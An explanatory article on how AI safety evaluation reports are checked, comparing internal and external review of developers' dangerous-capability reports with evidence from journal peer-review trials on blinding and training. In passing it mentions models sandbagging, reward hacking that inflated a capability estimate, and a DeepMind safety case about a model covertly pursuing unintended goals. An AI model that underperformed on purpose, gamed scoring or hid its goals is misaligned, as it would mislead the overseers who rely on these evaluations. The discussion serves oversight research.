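# Do blinding, reviewer training and external review make AI safety evaluation reports more reliable?

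## What an AI safety evaluation report claims, and what counts as catching an error

In an AI safety evaluation report, the developer of an AI model gives the results of safety tests and draws a conclusion about the model's risk. Developers publish these reports as system cards, model cards, risk reports or safety cases. The evidence comes largely from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or automating AI research. Developers usually conclude that the model lacks the capability tested, or that their safeguards contain it.

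The people who draw that conclusion work for the company that wants to release the model, and they also make ordinary mistakes. Scientific journals have a much longer history of asking reviewers to find mistakes, and researchers have run randomised trials of ways to improve journal review, including masking (hiding authors' names and institutions from reviewers) and reviewer training. It is unclear how far those trials apply to AI. A journal reviewer reads a manuscript, whereas a reviewer of an evaluation report may need access to an unreleased model. The evidence on AI reports consists of case studies. Both bodies of evidence are hard to interpret without a clear idea of what an error in an evaluation report is and what counts as a reviewer catching one.

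### From test to release decision

A developer first chooses a threat to test for. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, describes this step as mapping specific pathways from a model's abilities to real harm. Staff then build a test and try to draw out the model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. This is called elicitation. They score the answers and compare the result with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer's own policy, or a law, requires stronger safeguards. Finally, they write a conclusion, and executives decide whether to release the model.

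Developers define thresholds in words rather than numbers. OpenAI has used two levels. "High" covers abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and requires safeguards before release. "Critical" covers abilities that could open new routes, and requires safeguards during development too. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

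Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model crosses a threshold of that second kind. Testing this directly would be dangerous, so its staff write 200 questions about why a laboratory procedure failed and how to fix it. Working virologists get 60% of them right on average. The developer decides beforehand to treat any score under 50% as evidence that the model falls short of the threshold. The model answers each question once, without tools, and a second language model marks the answers against a guide. The model gets 84 right, or 42%. The developer concludes in its report that the model cannot significantly help a novice, and releases it with ordinary safeguards.

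Real cases are harder to judge, mostly because they lack a clear cutoff like the 50% line. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, and it asks for a strong argument instead. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research had become increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Without a cutoff, the conclusion depends more on reasoning, which a reviewer can dispute but not check by recalculating.

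### Where the errors enter

The invented biology test could go wrong at every step. Say that 20 of the 200 questions have a wrong answer in the marking guide, so that the model scored nothing on them however good its answers were. Say also that the model would have got another 18 of the sound questions right with a search tool and room to reason, and that the automated marker gave credit for six answers too vague for anyone to use. Correcting these errors one after another moves the score like this:

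| Correction, cumulative | Right answers | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (as published) | 84 | 200 | 42.0% |
| Strike out the faulty questions | 84 | 180 | 46.7% |
| Add a search tool and room to reason | 102 | 180 | 56.7% |
| Disallow the vague answers | 96 | 180 | 53.3% |

The model is above the threshold, but a reviewer could find most of the errors and still reach the wrong decision. A reviewer who found the weak elicitation and the lax marking but missed the faulty questions would calculate a score of 96 out of 200, or 48%, and leave the decision unchanged.

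Some errors typically lower a score, and others typically raise it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) includes refusals, unsolvable or wrongly marked problems, and sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose, among the hazards that lower a score. Contamination raises scores because the questions or answers were in the training data or the model could look them up during the test. Reward hacking also raises scores because the model gets credit through a shortcut in the task or the scoring. Faulty test items can have either effect, since a badly built test environment may make a problem impossible or may give the model access to the answer file.

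Weak elicitation makes a model look less dangerous than it is, and the effect can be large. OpenAI cites a British government test of hacking ability in which letting the model use 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. Elicitation can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The AI Security Institute warns that evaluators overestimate ability if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later use for the test. An evaluator who gives the model far more resources than a real attacker would have may also overstate the threat.

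Misreported data can overstate or understate a result. The hypothetical developer might report 24% when the result was 42%, or publish the score of an earlier version of the model instead of the one it released.

An unsupported inference is harder to identify, because every number may be correct. The developer tested written troubleshooting but drew a conclusion about what a novice could do in a lab. It also based its 50% threshold on the performance of virologists, though nobody showed that a novice needs a virologist's help to do harm. Both gaps tend to make the danger look smaller than it is. A report can also overstate the danger, because a high score on a biology test may reflect textbook knowledge that would not help anyone carry out an attack in practice.

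A report that leaves out a threat almost always understates the danger. For example, the invented developer looked only at novices. Anthropic has a separate threshold for novel weapons, which concerns what a well-resourced team could achieve by using the model in place of scarce, world-leading specialists. A score on a test for novices isn't enough to determine that. A report can also cover a class of attacker but leave out some areas of hacking. The AI Security Institute found that performance varied so much between areas that a low score in one was not enough to judge how much a model might help in others.

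A developer's staff have more reason to look for errors that overstate danger than for errors that understate it, because overstating danger costs the developer money in delays and extra safeguards, while understating it lets the release go ahead. If outside review adds something that internal review does not, it is probably in finding errors that understate danger.

### Who checks a report now

At Anthropic, in-house experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, and other employees then comment on weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The company says it will usually also seek comments from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then send the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees.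 At least 200 employees receive the final unredacted text.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* instead gives the main checking role to a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own leaders. The group makes recommendations that senior management can accept or reject, under the oversight of a board committee. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so this arrangement may not last.

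All of this is internal review, meaning review by the developer's own employees, however separate they are from the report's authors. External review is less regular. Anthropic commits to a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a model past its threshold for automated AI research and the published version omits so much that outsiders could not judge the conclusion. The Trust may also request a review, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

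### Three forms of external review

In a methodology review, outsiders examine how the developer runs and interprets its tests, without repeating them. OpenAI chose this approach for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. The company retrained the model for harmful tasks to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do, then asked outside assessors to criticise the methods and results. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the big laboratories could have repeated the work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a more recent case, a six-week pilot in which staff of Transluce, an AI research organisation, are to work at OpenAI's offices and review the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour.

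Independent testing means outsiders test the model themselves. They may use their own methods or repeat some of the developer's tests to see whether they get the same results. OpenAI also invites specialists to try a model and fill in surveys about its usefulness. This is a borderline case because the specialists work with the model directly, but OpenAI uses their answers in its own assessment.

Outsiders who review a finished report judge whether its evidence supports its conclusion. Anthropic asks such reviewers whether the report contains enough information, whether the redactions are reasonable, how strong the reasoning is, where they disagree and what would reduce the risk. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported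 its conclusion.

The three forms of assessment catch different errors, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). A methodology review can expose a test that measures the wrong ability, but not faults that appear only when someone runs the test. Repeating the test can reveal those faults, as well as scoring bias and sensitivity to small changes in wording. People who read the finished argument can spot a developer treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, but they see how the developer designed the safeguards, not how the safeguards operate. The Forum is an association of AI developers, and these are its members' judgements about practice. It did not measure how many errors each form finds.

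They still fit the invented biology test reasonably well. A methodology reviewer would object to "one attempt, no tools" but could only guess at the 18 extra answers. An outside tester with better tools would find most of those answers but might never learn that the developer's marking guide was wrong. Someone with only the published report could question little besides the inference from written questions to laboratory work and the missing class of attacker.

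Some arrangements combine the forms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four outside organisations for a pilot inside the company's laboratories: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they are to receive model versions, source code, training data and conversations with the researchers concerned, depending on the task.

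### Three ways to measure a review

Researchers can ask editors or other judges to rate a review on qualities such as thoroughness, constructive tone and whether the reviewer gave reasons. They can insert errors (called seeded errors) into a document and count the share that reviewers find. They can also check whether the authors changed the report or the decision after the review.

A review can be rated highly and still miss most of the errors in a report. Suppose two reviewers read an evaluation report seeded with ten errors. One writes three courteous pages, comments on every section, backs each remark with a reference and finds two of the errors. The other sends half a page of blunt notes and finds seven. A judge who does not know where the errors are may well give the courteous review 4.5 out of 5 and the blunt one 2.5, because the judge can see the first review's courtesy, detail and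 references but not the eight errors it missed.

Experimenters who plant errors in a report know how many they planted, so they can calculate the share that reviewers catch. They can't do this with a real report, because the total number of errors is unknown. The result depends on which errors they plant. Arithmetic mistakes are easier to plant than the omission of a threat, and probably easier to find. A reviewer who objects to everything will also score well unless the experimenters count false alarms.

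Changes are the measure closest to what matters, but they need interpreting. In the biology example, removing the faulty questions changes the published score from 42% to 46.7% but doesn't affect the release decision, while making all the corrections reverses the grounds for that decision. A developer may also accept trivial suggestions and refuse an important one, and a review of a sound report should change very little. This measure works best when there is a written record. For gpt-oss, OpenAI recorded which of the assessors' recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for declining the others. METR (2026) published both an original and an updated version of its review of Anthropic's report, with an appendix on the differences.

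### When an outsider has caught what insiders missed

A change after an outside review does not show that internal review had failed. For that stronger claim, four things need to be true:

1. The error was in the developer's work.
2. The developer had completed its internal review.
3. An outsider raised the error first.
4. The developer, or later evidence, confirmed that it was an error.

Many instructive corrections fail this test. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after human reviewers found reward hacking among the successes. This shows how much a careful check can matter, but the inflated figure was METR's own. The omission of elicitation techniques in 2024 was a fault in the developer's work, but Anthropic reported that its own internal document had disclosed it.

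The requirement that internal review be complete excludes much of the most useful outside advice. The gpt-oss assessors made recommendations that led OpenAI to change its final retraining procedure, but the work was still under way, so we can't know whether employees would later have noticed the same problems. Under Anthropic's current rules, it is easier to establish that internal review came first, because external reviewers receive a Risk Report after executives have approved it, within a week of its submission to the board and the Trust. The company hopes that external review will eventually be finished before the board and the Trust consider the report. Outside comments would then be more likely to affect a decision, but it could become harder to tell whether internal reviewers would have caught the same errors themselves.

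Confirmation is the hardest condition to meet when the alleged error is in reasoning. A wrong answer in a marking guide is wrong no matter who points it out, but METR's judgment that an argument does not support its conclusion is an expert disagreement until Anthropic agrees or later evidence supports METR's judgment.

This test is strict, so it will miss some errors that reviewers do catch. OpenAI has its outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and must approve what they publish about its unreleased models. If an assessor reports an error in confidence and the company corrects it without announcing the fix, the error may never appear in a public count.

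## Four views on what would make review catch more errors

People who want better reviews of AI evaluation reports disagree mainly about why reviewers miss errors. Some say reviewers defer to famous names and have rarely had any training. Others think that a company's staff share the authors' blind spots, while outsiders see too little of the evidence. Developers tend to argue that their own staff are best placed to find errors, and that outsiders should help where they can add something. A fourth group wants developers to publish enough for anyone to check. A person can hold several of these views at once, as METR does, but a developer with two weeks left before a release has to choose where to put the effort.

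### Mask the authors and train the reviewers

Supporters of this view think editors should hide authors' identities from reviewers and teach reviewers where mistakes usually lie. The view comes from journals and conferences, so applying it to AI reports is an extrapolation. Its supporters say that reviewers give authors the benefit of the doubt when they see a well-known institution on a manuscript. They also point out that most reviewers learn by doing, and that nobody tells them which errors they missed. Both remedies are fairly cheap, and neither requires access to confidential material. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, already hides authors' names from reviewers, and editors of the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, have run trials of both masking and training.

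Reputation could matter even more for AI reports. A handful of companies write most of them, and a reviewer probably has an opinion of each company before opening the document. With so few companies, masking would be difficult, because either the description of the model or the developer's own thresholds would identify the company. Training is easier to apply to AI reports. A reviewer can learn to ask how many attempts the model had at each question, or who checked the marking guide.

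Some advice for reviewers of AI reports resembles blinding, but it temporarily hides the developer's conclusions rather than its name. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They suggest that reviewers decide which parts of a safety case are weakest before reading the developer's opinion. They also want each reviewer to work alone before the group meets, so that nobody adopts a colleague's view too early.

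### Give outsiders deep access

Barrett and colleagues care more about who does the reviewing. They worry about the company's incentives and the report authors' confirmation bias. To counter that bias, they borrowed a technique from safety engineering and set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. DeepMind had assumed that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops nearly all human employees from doing so. The reviewers responded by citing the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth.

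They did this almost entirely from published documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that meaningful assurance requires independent access to a company's non-public technical and organisational information. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain that evaluators who can only send a model questions may miss an ability they would find by retraining the model or looking at its internal activity. They add that with more time and background information, evaluators could rerun and debug their tests, and so would be less likely to overstate a danger. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

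Some of the relevant evidence exists only inside the company. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR proposes to study developers' internal incidents and to ask whether training may be suppressing signs of worse misbehaviour. METR has already tried a broader arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than outside evaluators had received in earlier projects.

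Supporters of embedded evaluators would go further and have outsiders work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to do this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has since given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to roughly the same internal tools as its risk assessment teams. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* suggests that such access could help researchers find out whether a troubling incident was an isolated failure. An embedded evaluator might also hear about a test that the developer ran but left out of the report, an omission that someone with only the report would be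 unlikely to notice.

Giving reviewers access cannot fix weak tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make sure results mean much outside the test setting. An outside reviewer could correct every number in a report and still not know how the model will behave in use.

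### Let developers lead, with outside help

The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments can complement a developer's internal safety work but not replace it. A developer's staff know its systems and how they built them. An outsider who wants to repeat a test needs a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which are often hard to obtain. Few people combine skill at elicitation with deep knowledge of biology or hacking. On this view, a developer should ask for outside help where it is most useful, such as on a result close to a capability threshold or in a field where its own staff lack expertise. The Forum also thinks employees can supply some of the fresh perspective that outsiders bring, if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the tests.

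OpenAI accepts that insiders can fool themselves, and gives protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason for using outside assessors. It still prefers methodology review in some cases, as with gpt-oss. The Frontier Model Forum advises holding methodology reviews early, while staff can still change the test. This timing supports OpenAI's choice, because an early comment may prevent an error that a later reviewer could only point out.

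Speed is another reason to rely on insiders. The review of DeepMind's safety case took six people about one day a week for three months and produced a single round of comments. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that companies under commercial pressure would want something quicker, and leave open whether that is possible.

Outsiders also take up employees' time and create security risks. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reports Anthropic's statement that working with METR had required "significant science and engineering support", but questions whether giving evaluators basic access to a model has to be so hard. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues take such risks seriously but think companies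 could probably manage them with precautions that other industries already use.

The weakness of this view is that the company that wants to release the model also decides whom to ask, when, and about what. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses their private information.

### Publish enough for anyone to check

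A developer that picks its own reviewers has to guess who will spot the mistake. If it publishes the evidence instead, people with the right knowledge can come forward without an invitation. If the developer in the invented biology test had published its 200 questions and the marking guide, any virologist could have noticed the wrong answers. STREAM, a standard for what developers should disclose about their evaluations, calls for reports to contain enough detail for outsiders to judge them. Barrett and colleagues, who could review DeepMind's argument only because DeepMind had published it, also want other developers to publish theirs.

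But publishing those questions could contaminate later tests, and detailed advice on laboratory work could help an attacker. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* asks developers to disclose dangerous capabilities and their policies for handling them, but accepts that transparency sometimes conflicts with security. Barrett and colleagues propose that a developer who has to withhold evidence should say that it exists, explain its part in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Publication would then still depend partly on outsiders with access to the withheld evidence.

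Even an unusually open publication can leave out basic facts. The reviewers could not tell from DeepMind's documents whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro, or which of its employees would use the model.

### The questions that divide them

Researchers could test whether knowing who wrote a report changes what reviewers find. They could write a report about an invented model, seed it with errors and send it to two groups of reviewers, with a respected developer's name on one group's copies and no name on the other's. If reviewers of the anonymous copies found more errors, that would favour masking the developer's name. If they found the same errors but judged the report more harshly, masking would affect verdicts without improving detection. If the name made no difference, it would make more sense to work on what reviewers can see and who they answer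 to.

Seeded reports could also settle whether training helps reviewers find errors. Researchers would train a random half of the reviewers and, some months later, count the errors each half finds. Some members of the team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case had never worked on one before, which is mildly encouraging, but there was no comparison group, so the review can't show how much their structured method helped. The kind of error matters too. If training helped reviewers spot bad arithmetic but only virologists noticed wrong answers in the marking guide, the developer would do better to recruit specialists. If only people who had run the test could find its faults, that would support relying on insiders or giving outsiders the same access.

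Almost any extra reviewer will find something new, so a test of whether outsiders find different errors should compare them with extra reviewers from inside the company. Suppose a report has 20 seeded errors, and the developer's first internal team finds 10. A second internal team finds nine, but the first team had already found seven of those, so it adds two. An outside team also finds nine, but the first team had found only three of those, so it adds six. Since both additional teams found nine errors, the outsiders added more because their errors overlapped less with the first team's. If the two teams had added equal numbers, the developer could get the same benefit from its own staff, with less delay and less risk of leaks.

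There is little real-world evidence on whether external review catches more errors. In 2025 Anthropic had both an internal team and METR review its pilot report on the risk that its models would deliberately sabotage the company's work. Both agreed with the report's assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of its arguments and evidence. They may have agreed because the report was largely sound, or because the two groups think alike. We would learn more from comparing their objections one by one than from the fact that they agreed.

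Supporters of outside review also disagree about whether outsiders mainly lack access or independence. The two are hard to separate because the company usually controls both. METR lists 15 evaluation reports, and it worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. A study could test how much access matters by having reviewers list their objections to the public version of a report, then list their objections again after seeing the full version and the underlying data. If the second list were much longer, that would support giving reviewers deeper access.

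To test the effect of independence, researchers would keep reviewers' access the same and change who picks and pays them. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a common fund that would pick and pay reviewers in place of the companies. If reviewers chosen by the fund reported more serious errors than reviewers chosen by developers, lack of independence would look like the bigger problem. Researchers would need to ask both groups in confidence what they had found as well as what they had reported, since a reviewer who hopes to be invited back may see an error and play it down.

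Finding an error may not affect the report or the decision, though all four groups assume it will. METR found Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research inadequate but still accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared later. An objection to an argument can therefore be right without giving a reason to change the decision. METR (2026) also reviewed two successive versions of a separate sabotage report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later one. That would change the report, but not necessarily anything else.

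Dated records of what a company planned before a review, and what it did afterwards, would help decide between these views. If early private comments led companies to redo tests or add safeguards, that would favour developer-led review. If companies acted only after public criticism, that would favour publication. If they corrected the text but released their models on schedule in either case, catching more errors would do little good unless someone other than the developer could delay a release.

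## Does hiding authors' identities improve reviews or change verdicts?

Hiding authors' identities might help reviewers find more errors, or it might only stop them favouring famous authors. A reviewer of an AI evaluation report could overlook a wrong answer in the marking guide, or notice it and trust a well-known developer to have dealt with it. Researchers have tested both possible effects at journals and conferences, and the results for each are quite different.

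### Ratings of masked reviews

An early trial suggested that masking improves reviews. In *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review*, McNutt and colleagues (1990) sent each of 127 consecutive manuscripts submitted to the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* to two outside reviewers. One reviewer, chosen at random, received a masked copy. Reviews of masked copies averaged 3.5 on a five-point quality scale, compared with 3.1 for the others.

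Justice and colleagues (1998), in *Does masking author identity improve peer-review quality*, tested whether the benefit held more widely, at five American medical journals including *JAMA* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They decided beforehand that a difference of 0.5 points on a five-point scale would be important. For each of 92 manuscripts, one reviewer received a masked copy and another an unmasked one. Editors rated both reviews for 77 manuscripts, and the manuscripts' authors did so for 40. Masking changed editors' ratings by an estimated 0.1 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 0.4) and authors' ratings by −0.1 points (−0.5 to 0.4). Masked reviews had no more influence on editors' decisions than unmasked ones.

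The *BMJ* ran a larger trial, described in *Effect of Blinding and Unmasking on the Quality of Peer Review* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999). The researchers randomly divided 527 consecutive manuscripts into three groups, sent each manuscript to two reviewers, and randomly chose who got a masked copy. They also tested whether reviewers did better when their co-reviewer knew their name. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* (1999), by the same team, reports that masking made no difference to review quality, whether or not the co-reviewer knew the reviewer's name.

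It is unclear why the 1990 result did not recur. Reviewers guessing the authors' names is a poor explanation, because masking worked about as often in the five-journal trial (68% of the time) as in the 1990 one (73%). Justice and colleagues also found no difference when they looked only at manuscripts whose authors stayed hidden. Sample size is a better explanation. Both of Justice and colleagues' intervals reach 0.4, the gap that McNutt and colleagues found, so the five-journal trial alone is weak evidence against the earlier result. The *BMJ* trial is stronger evidence because its comparison of masked and unmasked reviews included 309 manuscripts. The 1990 result may have been partly luck, or it may have reflected the reviewers and rating habits of one journal.

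Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, combined the results of the three trials, which covered 1,024 reviews. The journals used different rating scales, so Bruce and colleagues expressed the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. The pooled benefit of masking was 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of −0.12 to 0.36. In one later *BMJ* trial, a standard deviation was about 0.7 points on a five-point scale. On that scale, the pooled benefit would be less than a tenth of a point, and the top of the interval would be about a quarter of a point. The *BMJ* researchers regarded 0.4 points as the smallest difference that would matter to an editor. Masking may therefore improve reviews slightly, but a large improvement looks unlikely.

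The three trials' results differed by more than chance would explain, so the average may not describe any particular journal. Bruce and colleagues also warn against treating the result as an argument against masking. In their view, masking is meant to make reviews fairer, and neither quality scores nor rejection rates measure fairness.

A more recent study in Finland found a small improvement, but it was not a randomised trial. Parmanne, Laajava and colleagues (2023), in *Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews*, compared reviews at the *Finnish Medical Journal* before and after it began masking authors in September 2017. Two assessors, who did not know which system a review came from, gave the masked reviews an average of 3.38 out of 5 and the earlier ones 3.22. Of the eight qualities they rated, only how fully the reviewer discussed the manuscript's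 originality showed a statistically significant improvement, and that has little to do with finding errors. The manuscripts may also have differed between the two periods, and the researchers did not adjust for any differences.

### Planted errors

Quality ratings don't show whether a reviewer is right, as van Rooyen and colleagues acknowledge of the scale the *BMJ* uses. Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, seeded errors instead. They took a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted for publication, altered it to introduce eight areas of weakness, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. Some received a copy without the authors' names, and some had to sign their reports. The 221 reviewers who replied commented on the following average numbers of weaknesses:

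| | Authors' names hidden | Authors' names shown |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer asked to sign | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Reviewer anonymous | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The 1.9 figure includes an extra group of reviewers who reviewed the paper as usual, without knowing they were in a study. They were there to show whether reviewers work harder when they know someone is watching.

Reviewers commented on about two of the eight weaknesses, whether or not they knew who the authors were. The widest gap in the table is between the two groups of masked reviewers, who differed only in whether they had to sign their reports, and even that gap was not statistically significant. Nearly half of the reviewers never replied, and those who did may not be typical. But non-response is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit from masking unless the reviewers who didn't reply differed greatly between groups.

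A later trial used a paper with much more famous authors. Kanu Okike and his colleagues made up a study of communication and safety during surgery, put five subtle errors into it, and listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. The journal *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* sent it out for review. According to Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016), 62 reviewers saw the names and 57 did not. Both groups found fewer than one of the five errors on average, with no difference between them.

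Okike told Retraction Watch that the significance of this was unclear, because he had designed the errors to be subtle and reviewers may have been looking at larger issues. Another reason for caution is that reviewers missed nearly all the errors, which left little room for even a useful measure to show an effect. The *BMJ* paper is a better test in this respect, since its reviewers found about a quarter of the weaknesses.

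The two trials covered only one paper each, but they included 340 reviewers in total and had the same result. If deference to famous names were a major reason why reviewers overlook mistakes, reviewers should have found more mistakes in the orthopaedic paper when they didn't know that two past presidents of their profession had written it, but they did not. Most reviewers probably lacked the time or knowledge to check, or weren't in the habit of checking, and hiding names doesn't change that.

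### Famous authors get kinder verdicts

Seeing the authors' names did affect what Okike's reviewers recommended. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports that 87% of those who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who didn't. Because the groups were small, the 95% interval for this 19-point difference runs from roughly 4 to 33 percentage points. Reviewers who saw the names also rated the methods, the results and most other aspects of the paper about one point higher out of ten, even though they had found just as many errors as the masked reviewers.

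The trial had no version with an obscure author, so it can't show whether an unknown name does any harm. According to Veeva's *testing for the presence of authorship bias in peer review*, the investigators chose not to preregister the trial, so it had no public analysis plan fixed in advance.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports a preregistered experiment that compared the effects of a famous and an obscure author's name on reviews of the same paper. It used a finance paper by two of the researchers, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute, so reviewers' opinion of the institute could not explain a difference in the reviews. Neither had posted the paper online or presented it, and a reviewer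 who searched for the title would have found nothing.

The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited more than 3,300 people to review the paper. In the main comparison, the invitation named nobody, and the manuscript then showed Inoua's name, Smith's name or neither. The researchers never showed both. This gave 313 reports:

| Author shown on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended minor revision or acceptance |
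|---|---|---|---|
| The novice | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| Nobody | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| The Nobel laureate | 102 | 23% | 59% |

The manuscript fared better with the laureate's name than with no name, and worse with the novice's. Reviewers also judged whether the data supported the conclusions, as reviewers of AI evaluation reports must. About a fifth agreed that the data did when the manuscript carried the novice's name, compared with a little over a third when it carried no name and nearly three fifths when it carried the laureate's. The data and conclusions were the same in all three cases. Huber and colleagues did not plant errors, however, so the experiment can't show whether the harsher reviewers had noticed more real faults.

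When the invitation named the author, 38.5% of those who replied agreed to review the laureate's paper, compared with 28.5% for the novice's. The people who agreed to review the novice's paper after seeing the name were more lenient than those who had accepted an anonymous invitation. This partly offset the harm of having an unknown name. The remaining disadvantage compared with full masking was no longer statistically significant, but the laureate's advantage remained.

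### Evidence from a computer science conference

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) measured the effect of fame more ordinary than a Nobel laureate's on 500 real submissions to a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the conference's reviewers into two equal groups, only one of which could see authors' names and affiliations. Nearly every paper got two reviewers from each group.

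The researchers averaged the two masked reviews of each paper as a measure of its quality, then tested whether reviewers who saw the names were more favourable than that measure would predict. A famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable score by 1.63 (95% interval 1.05 to 2.53), an author at a top university by 1.58 (1.09 to 2.29), and an author at a top company by 2.10 (1.31 to 3.35). A paper that would otherwise have a 25% chance of a favourable score would have about a 35% chance with a famous author and about a 41% chance with an author at a top company.

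These estimates may be too high. Two masked reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.38, so their average is a rough guide to quality. If famous authors tend to write better papers, masked reviewers will have missed some of that extra quality, and the estimates will include it in the effect of seeing a famous name. The estimates may also be too low. No reviewer saw names on the manuscripts, so those who were allowed to know them had to look on the conference's website, which some may not have done.

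Authors' names also influenced who reviewed which papers. Before the conference assigned papers, reviewers said which ones they would like to review. Those who could see the authors' names chose about 20 papers each, compared with 25 for those who could not, and favoured papers from top universities and companies. The two groups may therefore have had different sorts of people reviewing the same paper, which Tomkins and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their comparison.

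### Why the studies of verdicts disagree

Other studies have found smaller effects. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts while varying the author's country and university, and found that both had weak effects. An earlier experiment by the economist Rebecca Blank, which Tomkins and colleagues summarise, covered 1,498 papers submitted to the *American Economic Review*. Hiding authors' identities made no significant difference for those at the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked institutions, but those at mid-ranked institutions did better when reviewers could see who they were.

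The results may differ partly because reviewers can infer more from some names than from others. They learn little about one abstract from a university's name, whereas a Nobel laureate's name reminds reviewers in the same field of decades of admired work. The effect was also smaller with the two past presidents than with the laureate, though the trials differed in too many other ways for a fair comparison.

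The *BMJ* trial with planted weaknesses is harder to reconcile with the orthopaedic result, because masking made reviewers more lenient. The odds that a masked reviewer would recommend rejection were half those of a reviewer who knew who the authors were (95% interval 0.3 to 1.0). The finance experiment suggests one explanation, which is that masking removes an advantage from famous authors and a handicap from obscure ones. Masking would therefore have helped the *BMJ* paper if reviewers thought little of its authors or had never heard of them.

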